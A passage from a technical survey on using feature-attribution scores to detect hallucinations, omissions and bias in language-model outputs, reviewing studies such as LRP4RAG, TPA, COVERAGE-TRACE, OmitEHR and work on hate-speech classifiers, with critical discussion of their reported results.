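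Xu and colleagues misspelled, capitalised or added words in 50,000 sentences and collected 2,200 cases in which a reasonable translation turned into an unrelated one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave the source a slightly larger share of the influence in these hallucinations than in the original translations. Unlike the original translations, the hallucinations drew on a small part of the source sentence, mostly its beginning, and each output word drew on nearly the same source words as the one before.

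In *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) applied integrated gradients to a Romanian–English system and found that the influence was spread over more of the source in hallucinations. Their result is compatible with the seemingly opposite one above because Xu and colleagues averaged over the whole translation, while Tang and colleagues looked at one output token at a time. The invented numbers below show how four source words might share the influence on each output word. Entropy measures how evenly the influence is spread.

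| | Normal translation | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Shares for the first output word | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Shares for the second output word | 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Cosine similarity of the two rows above | 0.12 | 1 |
| Entropy for each output word | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| Average shares over four output words | 0.25 each | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |

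In the normal translation, each output word relies on one source word and every source word is used, whereas in the hallucination every output word relies loosely on the same two source words. The hallucination's influence is therefore more spread out for each output word but more concentrated overall. Tang and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.9 for hallucinations and 3.5 for good translations. Because this difference is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.5 in both groups, entropy alone would misjudge many sentences.

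Xu and colleagues used their patterns to build a detector, a tiny network with nine inputs. They trained it on about 1,000 artificial examples and tested it on 831 translations of unaltered sentences, which bilingual annotators had labelled. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination above a random translation that isn't a hallucination. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

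| Detector | English–Chinese | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in LRP scores | 0.965 | 0.914 |
| The same patterns in attention weights | 0.686 | 0.701 |
| A language model trained on artificial hallucinations | 0.933 | 0.456 |
| Similarity of meaning (LASER) | 0.753 | 0.895 |
| The translation model's own probability | 0.498 | 0.377 |

The model's probability was useless for detecting hallucinations because it could be low for faithful translations with rare words and high for hallucinations made of common ones. The static pattern contributed most to the detector's success, since the AUROC fell to 0.800 and 0.766 without it.

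Hallucinations made up 27% and 45% of these test sets, far more than in ordinary use, so Xu and colleagues also translated 10,000 news sentences and read the 20 translations that the detector ranked as most suspicious. Nine were hallucinations. When they set a strict threshold and also required the similarity measure to agree, eight of the nine flagged translations were hallucinations. This is good evidence that attribution can reveal a complete breakdown in translation. But the detector often wrongly flagged garbled translations that did follow the source, and the study did not cover translations with a single invented detail.

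### Predicting whether a question-answering model is right

*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) uses attribution to predict a different kind of error. The model, RoBERTa, answers a question by selecting words from a passage. Ye and Durrett trained it on one set of questions and tested it on three others, where it made more mistakes. In one of these sets, SQuAD-Adv, each passage ends with a distracting sentence that contains a false answer.

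For each answer, they computed LIME scores for all input words and summed them by word class and location, for instance over all proper nouns in the question. They reasoned that a model that gives little weight to the names in a question is more likely to be wrong. They then trained a classifier on 500 answers labelled right or wrong. The table shows how often it classified new answers correctly.

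| Information used | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probability alone | 62.6% | 67.0% | 63.1% |
| Top five probabilities, text lengths and word classes | 63.6% | 71.2% | 64.7% |
| All of these plus LIME scores | 70.3% | 72.0% | 65.7% |

The full classifier beat the model's own probability on all three sets. The fairer comparison is with the second row, which has the same information except for the LIME scores. LIME added almost seven percentage points on SQuAD-Adv but no more than one on the other two. Attribution may be most useful when errors have a common cause that is visible in the input, such as a planted distraction.

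Adding up scores by word class also discards information about which words were important. *CATfOOD* (2023) notes this limitation and adds features computed from the internal representations of the high-scoring words.

### Detectors for retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents that a search system has fetched and placed in the prompt. Source influence is harder to interpret here than in translation, because answers can also draw on what the model learned in training, and even a well-supported answer contains connecting words that depend little on the documents.

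In *LRP4RAG*, Hu, He and colleagues (2024) used LRP to measure how much each document word contributed to an answer. They studied 989 answers from each of two Llama models in RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators marked unsupported statements. The documents typically had more influence on supported answers than on unsupported ones, but the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. Flagging answers whose average score fell below a threshold classified about 60% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers correctly, compared with 52% for flagging every answer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, none of five thresholds did better than treating every answer as supported, which would have been correct 60% of the time.

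The trained classifiers use the whole sequence of word scores, compressed to a fixed length, and the best ones reached 69% and 70% on the two models. On a second dataset of 2,000 Qwen2.5-3B answers to questions from the Dolly collection, four such classifiers reached between 58.5% and 64.2%. A threshold on perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own text, reached 56.5%. The word scores usually beat the model's own probability, but that means little here because accepting every answer would have been right 63% of the time. A classifier that reads the model's internal states directly reached 73.1%.

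Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, divide the probability of each answer token among seven sources: the question, the documents, the earlier answer tokens, the current token, the feed-forward layers, the starting embedding and the final normalisation. (The feed-forward layers are thought to store much of what a model learned in training. The final normalisation rescales the model's internal state just before output.) The method works as follows:

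1. After each step inside the network, convert the internal state into a probability for the token that the model eventually wrote.
2. Credit each step with the change it made. The changes add up to the final probability.
3. Divide the credit for attention among the question, documents and answer tokens, roughly in proportion to the attention they received.
4. Average each source's credit over all nouns in the answer, over all verbs, and so on for 18 word classes. This gives 7 × 18 = 126 numbers.
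5. Train a classifier on these numbers, using answers labelled as supported or hallucinated.

In a hypothetical one-layer model, the probability of "1927" might be 0.01 at the start, 0.21 after attention, 0.51 after the feed-forward layer and 0.90 at the output, after normalisation. Each step is credited with the increase in probability it produces, so attention gets 0.20, the feed-forward layer 0.30 and normalisation 0.39. If 70% of the attention went to the documents, they get 0.14 of attention's 0.20.

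These credits do not measure the effect of removing the credited part. If an earlier layer copied a fact from the documents to the position of an answer token, and a later layer read it there, the credit for that later step goes to the answer rather than the documents. The credit for the normalisation is also hard to interpret, because the intermediate probabilities leave out this step, which the model always applies before output. The credit may therefore partly reflect inaccuracies in those probabilities.

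TPA still predicts hallucinations fairly well. The table compares its AUROC with that of two simple uncertainty measures and an earlier detector, *ReDeEP* (2024). ReDeEP flags answers in which the feed-forward layers contributed a lot and certain attention heads made little use of the documents.

| Answers | TPA | ReDeEP | Perplexity | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama2-7B | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.509 | 0.591 |
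| RAGTruth, Llama2-13B | 0.868 | 0.824 | – | – |
| RAGTruth, Llama3-8B | 0.821 | 0.729 | 0.624 | 0.702 |
| Dolly, Llama2-7B | 0.713 | 0.795 | 0.683 | 0.700 |
| Dolly, Llama2-13B | 0.816 | 0.842 | – | – |
| Dolly, Llama3-8B | 0.761 | 0.735 | 0.592 | 0.601 |

For most of the older methods on Dolly, the AUROC column in Lu and colleagues' table matches the correlations in *ReDeEP*, and one value is negative, which is impossible for an AUROC. The table above uses the AUROCs from *ReDeEP* instead, and on these TPA scores lower than ReDeEP for both Llama 2 models. The dashes replace figures that *ReDeEP* reports as identical to four decimal places for the 7B and 13B models, which is probably a copying error.

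TPA beats both uncertainty measures in all four rows where they can be compared. Its lead is clear on RAGTruth, but on Llama2-7B's Dolly answers it leads entropy by only 0.013. Dolly has only 100 answers per model, so a lead that small could be due to chance.

These results don't show that dividing each token's probability among seven sources improves detection. The seven credits add up to the token's probability, so the classifier can recover the model's average confidence in each word class, such as nouns or numbers. Lu and colleagues present this as an advantage, since low confidence is a warning sign. But perplexity averages over all words, so part of TPA's lead may come from treating confidence in a name differently from confidence in "the". Training the same classifier on only 18 average probabilities, one per word class, would test this, but Lu and colleagues don't report doing so.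 They did find that keeping the seven sources while dropping the word classes lowered performance in all seven settings.

### A warning sign that reverses between models

Lu and colleagues used estimated Shapley values to find which of the 126 features influenced their trained detectors. High credit for the final normalisation on numerals pushed the detector's verdict strongly towards "hallucination" for Llama2-7B, but towards "supported" for Llama2-13B. The document's influence on nouns mattered most for the Llama 2 models, while its influence on prepositions and similar words mattered most for Llama3-8B.

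The two Llama 2 models belong to the same family and differ mainly in size. If even they need opposite rules, we can't assume that a pattern that signals an unsupported answer in one model will do so in another. Each model needs its own labelled answers and its own trained detector, and an updated version may need new ones. Lu and colleagues similarly argue for learned detectors over fixed rules.

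They suggest that the larger model may use the normalisation differently. The difference could also come from the detectors. Many of the 126 features are probably correlated, and in the earlier example of the pronoun and the women's college, equally accurate models gave scores of opposite sign to the same feature. Comparing the feature's average in hallucinated and supported answers for each model would help decide between these explanations.

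Low document influence seems a more natural warning sign than anything about normalisation, but it doesn't always hold either, as the translation results showed. Its meaning also depends on how often a model answers correctly from memory, which differed between tasks A and B in the section on logic and mathematics. The evidence on retrieval-augmented generation comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. All these detectors need access to the model's internals, so users of most commercial models can't run them.

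### Detectors that also read the text

Other detectors use attribution only to select passages, which a language model then reads. A second version of LRP4RAG selects the 20% of document sentences with the highest attribution scores and also asks the model to pick the most important sentences. A language model then checks whether the two selections agree with each other and with the answer. This method correctly classified 77.2% of the Dolly answers by Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 64.2% for the best classifier that used scores alone.

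When Hu, He and colleagues removed each of the three checks in turn, accuracy fell by 3.4 to 7 percentage points. But every version they tested still used the sentences selected by LRP in at least one check, and they didn't try sentences selected at random or by similarity to the answer. The gain might therefore come from giving the language model a shorter text and several chances to detect a contradiction, rather than from attribution.

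Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, build a graph that links each segment of an answer to the text that influenced it. They start from LRP scores but count only words that carry meaning, such as nouns, verbs, names and negations. Each link's score is the highest score of any such word in the earlier segment. They observed that hallucinated segments tend to draw more on the answer so far and less on the retrieved documents, a pattern that is also normal for connecting phrases.

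The detector, SIRG, then gives AlignScore each answer segment and the segments linked to it. AlignScore is a small language model trained to judge whether two texts agree, and Hu, Li and colleagues trained it further on labelled answers. SIRG flags the whole answer if the share of segments judged unsupported exceeds a chosen limit.

| Model in RAGTruth | Share of all answers that are supported | Share of answers passed by SIRG that are supported | Share of supported answers that SIRG passes |
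|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 48% | 74% | 80% |
| Llama-13B | 60% | 78% | 86% |

SIRG did better overall than the version of LRP4RAG that reads text, which passed 76% and 75% of the supported answers with slightly lower precision. Still, about a quarter of the answers that SIRG passed were unsupported. The study doesn't compare SIRG with the model's own output probability. It also doesn't test AlignScore on the full documents or on passages chosen by a search engine, so it's unclear how much the graph contributes. Linking each segment to its 15 strongest sources gave the best results, while a rule that usually kept one or two did worse. That suggests the detector benefits from more text.

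An experiment by Cohen-Wang and colleagues includes one of these missing comparisons. They took Llama 3 8B's answers to questions from two datasets and used ContextCite to find the sentences that had most influenced each answer. They then gave a language model only these sentences and asked whether one could conclude that the answer was accurate. The probability of "yes" predicted correctness better when the model received only these sentences than when it received the whole context.

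This use of attribution is more convincing than treating high influence as a good sign, because a second reader can notice that the model misread an influential sentence. It fails if the second reader makes the same mistake, or if the model answered from memory and no sentence has a meaningful score.

### Scores used as citations

Importance scores can also serve as citations, which let readers judge for themselves whether the documents support an answer. MIRAGE, which Qi, Sarti and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the documents to find the answer tokens that the documents affected. It then uses gradients to trace each of these tokens to parts of the documents. Its citations agreed well with those of human annotators, and for long answers they were about as good as the citations the model wrote when asked to cite its sources.

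TokenShapley, by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), is designed for single details such as a year or a name. It combines Shapley values with a search for context tokens whose internal representations resemble that of the answer token. On four benchmarks, it was 11% to 23% more accurate than earlier methods. Because the method relies on resemblance, a passage may score highly because it resembles the answer, even if it did not influence the model.

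Comparing citations with human judgements tests whether the cited passage supports the answer, which is what most readers want to know. It does not test whether the passage influenced the model, so if the model relied on the wrong passage, a method that correctly identified that passage would score lower.

Support is different from truth. Lu and colleagues and *ReDeEP* both assume that the retrieved documents are correct, so they count an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated document as a success. An unsupported statement can also be true. One answer in RAGTruth says that sesame milk is made by grinding the seeds to a powder and mixing them with water, and cites the second passage. The annotator marked this as a hallucination because the passages don't give the method, but added that it might be correct. Removing the second passage would show whether it influenced the statement, and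 reading the passage shows that it doesn't support the statement, but checking whether the statement is true requires a source outside the prompt.

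## Finding what a summary left out

A summary of a patient's record can be true and fully supported by the record but still leave out an allergy. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians checked 147 AI-written summaries of patient records and flagged 46 omissions but only five hallucinations.

Importance scores divide the probability of text the model wrote among parts of the input, so an omitted fact leaves nothing to score. One could score a sentence the model should have written, such as "The patient is allergic to penicillin", but only someone who already knows about the omission can choose that sentence. Tan and colleagues did not have this problem when they studied instructions that a model gave too little weight, because each failure had a specific wrong token.

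Models that simply read both texts have trouble with omissions too. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked for the missing lines. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of missing lines it found with the share of its answers that were right, averaged 71.2%. Three of the models scored 86% or more when asked to find inserted lines. Fu and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to find because a gap contains no token for the model to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7% on average.

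Those models date from early 2025, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultation. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the model scored a flawed note below its correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions.

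### Passages with almost no influence

The omitted fact is still in the source, so one can look there for passages that had almost no influence on the output. This works moderately well for translation. For *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had professional translators mark omissions in 18 translation directions, then measured how much the translation model had used each source token on average. Low use was the best sign of an omission among the methods they tested. It ranked 77% of pairs of translations correctly by the severity of their omissions, compared with 56% for the probability the model assigned to its translation.

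An unused source word is suspicious in a translation, which should convey everything in the source. But a summary should leave out most of its source, so most passages should have little influence on it, and an irrelevant passage can get the same attribution score of zero as one that was wrongly omitted.

A passage can also score low because the source repeats its content. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that for about a fifth of the questions they checked in a benchmark of long documents, a required fact also appeared outside the marked passage. They gave four models six pages that included such a copy. When they covered only the marked passage, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct, but when they covered every copy they had found, only 20% to 53% did. ContextCite scored the marked passage about a third as high as comparable passages without a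 copy. All the copies together scored about as much as one uncopied passage, so adding up their scores would largely solve the problem if one could find every copy. Clinical notes also repeat facts, and Fox and colleagues found 32% of the facts in their corrected notes in more than one place.

A third possibility is that the model had already learned the fact in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three models on cybersecurity texts and compared importance scores from before and after the training. With ContextCite and two other methods based on removing passages, scores shifted downwards after training. They then tried to use the scores to distinguish passages the model had trained on from passages it had never seen. The best of four methods was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This problem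 matters more for news or encyclopedia articles than for private records, since a model is unlikely to have learned a particular patient's allergy in training.

For translation, whether a score is positive or negative can be more informative than its size. In *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2022) delete a phrase from the source sentence and recompute the probability of the same translation. If the probability rises, the translation probably omits that phrase. In their example, a German translation leaves out "after landing", and its probability rises when those words are deleted from the English.

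This method detected omissions better than a model trained on artificial omissions, with F1 scores of 20.4% against 10.6% for English–German and 36.5% against 15.9% for Chinese–English. But when linguists checked the flagged phrases, only 36% and 14%, respectively, were real omissions. The method also depends on the model assigning a lower probability to a translation that leaves out a phrase. A model asked for a summary doesn't lower the probability for every omission, so deleting an unused sentence from the source should barely change the summary's probability, whether or not the summary should have included that sentence.

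### Changing one fact and keeping the summary

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, ask a narrower question, which is whether a summary covers one particular fact. They replace the fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measure how much less likely the same summary becomes. Let L(S | X) be the average log-probability of the tokens in summary S given the source X, which is also MExGen's target, and let X′ be the edited source. Then

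Δ = L(S | X) − L(S | X′).

If the summary states the fact, changing that fact in the source should make the summary less likely, so Δ should be clearly positive. If the summary omits it, Δ should be close to zero. The omission score is −Δ, averaged over up to three edits. It is a removal effect with the sign reversed, except that the baseline is a different fact instead of a blank.

In one example, a speaker in a meeting says that "7 in 10—nearly three quarters—of primary schools" are doing well. One summary repeats "nearly three quarters", and the other replaces it with "a large share". Karkehabadi and colleagues make three edited versions of the source, in which "three quarters" becomes "two thirds", "one half" or "one third". On average, Δ is 0.081 higher for the summary that repeats "nearly three quarters". If both summaries were 20 tokens long, the edits would reduce that summary's probability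 by a factor about five times as large as for the other.

The edit in this example leaves "7 in 10" in place, so the source still contains the original fact in other words. Part of the effect may therefore come from removing words that the summary copied, rather than from changing what the source says.

For the full test, Karkehabadi and colleagues took 80 reference summaries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts with summaries, and made a copy of each, using fixed rules to remove one fact or make it vaguer. The facts were mostly reasons for decisions, qualifications and quantities. Four open models computed the probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the altered copies from the originals.

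| What changes in the source | Falcon-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact, averaged over up to three edits | 0.825 | 0.802 | 0.764 | 0.814 |
| The fact, one edit | 0.779 | 0.756 | 0.713 | 0.764 |
| One edit meant for another example | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.543 | 0.533 |
| The fact is deleted | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.731 | 0.764 |
| Unrelated text is deleted | 0.493 | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.527 |
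| Nothing (summary's probability alone) | 0.581 | 0.601 | 0.591 | 0.603 |
| The fact, one edit, adjusted for harmless rewording | 0.610 | 0.594 | 0.591 | 0.624 |

The best method that only reads the text uses a small model to judge whether the summary implies the fact, and it reached 0.640. Another baseline, which included Qwen2.5-14B's judgement, reached 0.622. A stronger model might do much better if asked directly whether the summary states the fact, but the paper doesn't test one.

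The edits must target the right fact, since edits meant for other examples did little better than guessing. Replacing the fact worked no better than deleting it, so measuring the effect of deleting it would have worked about as well as a single edit.

Averaging over several edits helped less than it appears to in the first two rows of the table. When Karkehabadi and colleagues picked one edit per fact at random, Falcon-7B averaged 0.809 over 20 repetitions and never fell below 0.794. The fixed choice of edits that produced the table's 0.779 was therefore unusually poor. Averaging gained 0.046 over that fixed choice, but only about 0.016 over a typical single edit.

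The last row tests whether the score responds to meaning or to wording. Suppose the source and the summary both call a plan "cheap". Changing the source to "expensive" might lower the summary's average log-probability by 0.05, and changing it to "inexpensive" might lower it by 0.04. Only the difference of 0.01 can come from the change in meaning. Karkehabadi and colleagues subtract the effect of rewording in this way. If the score responded only to meaning, the subtraction would change nothing. The AUROC was between 0.713 and 0.779 for one edit, but it fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 after the subtraction, slightly below the best text-only method.

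So much of the original success seems to come from recognising copied words. The originals often share words with the source, and the copies with omissions were made by removing such words. A fact that a summary states in its own words could therefore look omitted. The size of the drop is uncertain, because four pairs had no usable rewording and subtracting a second noisy measurement can lower the AUROC by itself. Software also generated the rewordings, and some may have changed the meaning.

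The method can also fail on vague wording, because a sentence can depend on a fact without conveying it. In one pair, the original has "two years" and the altered copy has "several years". Changing the source to "four years" affected the vague version slightly more, so the method ranked the two in the wrong order.

Omissions made by rule may also differ from those that models produce. Dale and colleagues retested their detectors on translations from a model whose attention to the source they had weakened. The measure of source use fell from 0.77 to 0.62, and a method that compares the meanings of the source and the translation performed best. In COVERAGE-TRACE, 12 of the 80 pairs had construction faults, such as an edit that missed a second mention of the fact. Without these pairs, the averaged scores were similar, between 0.749 and 0.821.

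### Deciding what belongs in the summary

COVERAGE-TRACE needs someone to name the fact to check, and a hospital record contains hundreds of candidates. OmitEHR therefore splits the problem in two. A sentence is salient if a clinician would include its content in the summary, and covered if the summary contains that content. The detector looks for sentences that are salient but not covered:

candidate omissions = (the K most salient sentences) ∩ (sentences the summary does not cover).

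Lin and colleagues use clinicians' summaries to learn which sentences in a patient's notes are salient. They collected notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, 2.9 million sentences in total, and had GPT-5-mini label each sentence by whether its content appeared in the clinician's summary of the stay. They then trained a small model to predict these labels from the sentence and the rest of the record. To check a new summary, this model selects the 100 most salient sentences and a language model checks whether the summary covers each one, with no importance scores used in either step.

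On 750 new admissions, the salience model had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.806 when GPT-5-mini judged salience directly. The salience model had an advantage in this test because it had learned from the same kind of labels. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, GPT-5-mini scored higher, at 0.857 compared with 0.820, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A blinded review of summaries that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for 25 admissions gives better evidence. Two clinicians independently judged the ten top-ranked candidate omissions from each detector.

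| | OmitEHR | Language model judges salience |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
| Confirmed omissions per summary, on average | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Candidates confirmed by both clinicians | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |

OmitEHR was also 5.6 to 6.7 times cheaper, at 3 to 13 cents per summary, because a language model reads only the selected sentences in its coverage check. These results show how many of the flagged sentences were real omissions, but not how many omissions the detector missed. It probably missed many, since the top 100 sentences contained only 52% of those labelled salient in the larger test. The review also included no sentences known to be covered or unimportant, so we can't tell how readily the clinicians would confirm a false candidate.

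Importance scores can help only with coverage. They cannot determine salience, because they measure how much the summary depended on a sentence, and a reader may need information the model did not use. A detector that treated influential sentences as the salient ones would miss the worst omissions. If the model ignored an allergy, for example, the allergy would score near zero and the detector would never check whether the summary included it.

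Salience also appears to be harder to judge than coverage. At least one clinician rejected 179 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, and the reasons included a lack of clinical importance for 82% of these and existing coverage for 37%. A score like Δ would have to compete on coverage with a language model that reads the sentence and the summary and judges whether they match.

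## Comparing scores on sensitive words with measured bias

Omissions are hard to measure because someone must first decide what belongs in a summary. Some kinds of bias are easier to measure, because a tester can change the group that a text mentions and see whether the output changes. One can then check whether high scores on sensitive words go with biased predictions. (GECOBench only checked whether scores fall on gendered words.)

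*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for hate speech detection, where a model labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic. A biased model might label a harmless comment toxic because it mentions Muslims.

### Two ways to measure bias

The first measure, individual unfairness, applies to a single prediction. For a comment x,

individual unfairness = | p(x) − average of p(x′) |,

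where p is the probability of the label the model gave to x, and the average is over versions x′ that name each of the other groups instead. If a model labels a comment about Muslims toxic with a probability of 70%, and the Christian and Jewish versions get 50% and 60%, the individual unfairness is 70 − 55 = 15 percentage points. Averaging before subtracting can hide bias, since versions with 50% and 90% would give an unfairness of zero. This can't happen for race and gender in the study, because each has only two groups.

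The second measure compares error rates between groups:

disparity = sum over groups g of | m(g) − average of m over all groups |.

Here m can be the accuracy, the false positive rate (the share of harmless comments labelled toxic) or the false negative rate (the share of toxic comments the model misses). With two groups, the disparity is the difference between their values of m. If the model misses 30% of toxic comments about one group and 20% about the other, the disparity is 10 points.

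The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on comments with the groups swapped, its average individual unfairness for race fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but the disparity in false negatives rose from 10 to 18 points. Such training teaches a model to ignore which group a comment names, but error rates can still differ because comments about different groups also differ in other ways, such as how openly they express hostility. None of the standard debiasing methods in the study improved every measure for every kind of bias.

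### Which scores flag biased predictions

The comments came from two datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and mentioned a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). Wang and colleagues left out comments with slurs, since a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, to classify the comments, and prompted three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to answer yes or no. They didn't let the prompted models reason before answering, because when they did, the scores fell mostly on the reasoning instead of the comment.

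They computed importance scores with 16 variants of common methods. For each prediction, they took the score of the sensitive word, or the score furthest from zero if there were several sensitive words. For each combination of group and predicted label, they calculated the correlation between these scores and individual unfairness, then averaged the absolute values of the correlations. The table shows some of the results for race on Civil Comments. The last column gives comprehensiveness, the removal test described earlier, in which a higher number means more faithful scores.

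| Method | Correlation with unfairness, BERT | Correlation with unfairness, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect, sign dropped | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Removal effect | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.2 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.7 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
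| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | – | 16.1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 6.0 |

(DecompX follows each token's contribution through the layers of the network. Wang and colleagues applied it only to BERT and RoBERTa.)

The best scores correlate with measured bias, but much less for Qwen3-4B than for BERT. BERT's correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation in unfairness, while Qwen3-4B's correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10%. The general pattern also held for the other models, for Jigsaw, and in a smaller test on the sentiment of tweets.

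It isn't surprising that removal effects did well, because they are measured in almost the same way as individual unfairness. Both record how the probability changes when the sensitive word is replaced, but removal effects replace it with a blank and individual unfairness replaces it with the name of another group. The two measures can still differ. If a model treats "Black" and "white" alike but is more likely to flag any comment that mentions race, the removal effect is large and the individual unfairness is zero.

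### Why size worked better than direction

Wang and colleagues turned each word's list of gradients into one score in two ways. They took the mean, which can be positive or negative, and the L2 norm (the length of the gradient vector), which is never negative. Suppose the gradients for two words are (3, −3, 1, −1) and (0.3, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1). Both means are zero, but the norms are about 4.5 and 0.45. The norms show that the model is ten times as sensitive to the first word. The means don't reflect this difference because the positive and negative numbers cancel.

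Wang and colleagues say the means are weak because they have to get the direction of each word's influence right. Individual unfairness doesn't depend on direction, since it counts a rise and an equal fall in probability the same. But the table suggests that cancellation between dimensions matters more than the sign. Removal effects aren't averaged over dimensions, and dropping their sign changed the correlation only from 0.62 to 0.66 for BERT and from 0.27 to 0.26 for Qwen3-4B.

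More faithful scores were not reliably better at detecting bias. On BERT, DecompX was the most faithful method in the removal tests but had a lower correlation with unfairness than attention weights. Unsigned removal effects had the highest correlation and nearly the lowest comprehensiveness. Their comprehensiveness was probably low partly because the words with the largest unsigned scores include some that support the label and some that oppose it, so removing them together changes the output little.

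A removal test checks whether a method correctly ranks all the words within one text. Detecting bias requires comparing only the scores of one kind of word across many texts. The bias measure also swaps words instead of masking them. A method can therefore pass the removal test and still be poor at detecting bias.

### Comparison with language models as judges

Wang and colleagues also asked language models to judge which of 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B on comments about race were biased. In one version, they asked the judge whether stereotypes or biases had influenced the prediction. In the other, they asked it to list the five words that had mattered most, and counted the prediction as biased if a sensitive word was among them. For comparison, they ranked the predictions by the length of the sensitive word's gradient and flagged the top half as biased.

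| How predictions were flagged | Number flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, asked about bias | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, lists five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked about bias | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, lists five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Length of the gradient, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

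The gradients separated the predictions far better. The half they flagged contained about 98% of the total unfairness. The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B's direct judgments (4.42 and 2.35) is uneven because that model flagged only a tenth of the predictions, so most of the unfairness would have remained in the other group even if every flag had been right. The versions that list words also did much worse than the gradients, although they too flagged about half of the predictions.

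The judges had a harder task because they had to guess how Qwen3-4B would respond to a different word, whereas the gradient is computed from the model itself. The prompt also asked GPT-OSS-120B about "your previous answer", although it was judging another model's answers. A newer judge might do better, and one that could run the swapped comment through Qwen3-4B would hardly need to guess.

The gap between 5.02 and 0.09 may also overstate how well gradients detect bias specifically. If the scores explain a probability, as the paper's notation suggests, they shrink when the model is confident. Changing almost any word has little effect at a probability of 99.9%, so both the gradient and the unfairness are small, while both can be large at 60%. Ranking the predictions by the model's uncertainty might therefore separate them fairly well without using the sensitive word. Wang and colleagues don't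 report this comparison. Within each combination of group and label, the split by gradient had a correlation of only 0.19 with unfairness, though still about twice as high as for any of the judges.

### Choosing the fairest model

A developer with several versions of a model might choose the one with the lowest scores on sensitive words. Wang and colleagues tested this approach with seven versions of each trained classifier and four prompts for each instruction-tuned model. They averaged the absolute scores over up to 500 comments and checked whether ranking the versions or prompts by this average gave the same order as ranking them by individual unfairness on the test set.

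Some attribution methods did well for some kinds of bias, but none consistently matched measuring individual unfairness directly on those same comments. For the instruction-tuned models, direct measurement ranked the versions perfectly. It has an advantage because it uses the same measure as the test, but that measure is also what a developer would want to know. For disparities in error rates, neither the scores nor direct measurement on the smaller set predicted the test results better than chance.

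Scores on sensitive words can show which of a model's predictions is more biased without showing which of two models is more biased, because debiasing can change the scale of the scores. In a hypothetical example, a sensitive word appears in two comments. With model A, its scores are 0.1 and 0.4, and the predictions are unfair by 2 and 8 points. With model B, its scores are 0.5 and 2, and the predictions are unfair by 1 and 4 points. Within each model, the higher score goes with the more biased prediction, but B has higher scores than A even though it is half as unfair.

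### Penalising the scores during training

Scores can also be part of training. Wang and colleagues added the average score of the sensitive words to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + α × average size of the scores on sensitive words.

A larger α more strongly discourages the model from relying on these words. Wang and colleagues tried several values and chose the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness on separate comments. They report that the penalty consistently reduced the disparity in false negatives for race, gender and religion. It also reduced the disparity in accuracy for gender and individual unfairness for race, usually with little loss of accuracy.

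The paper gives exact figures for integrated gradients, which it tested only on BERT and only for race. L1 and L2 are two ways to add up the gradients in the penalty.

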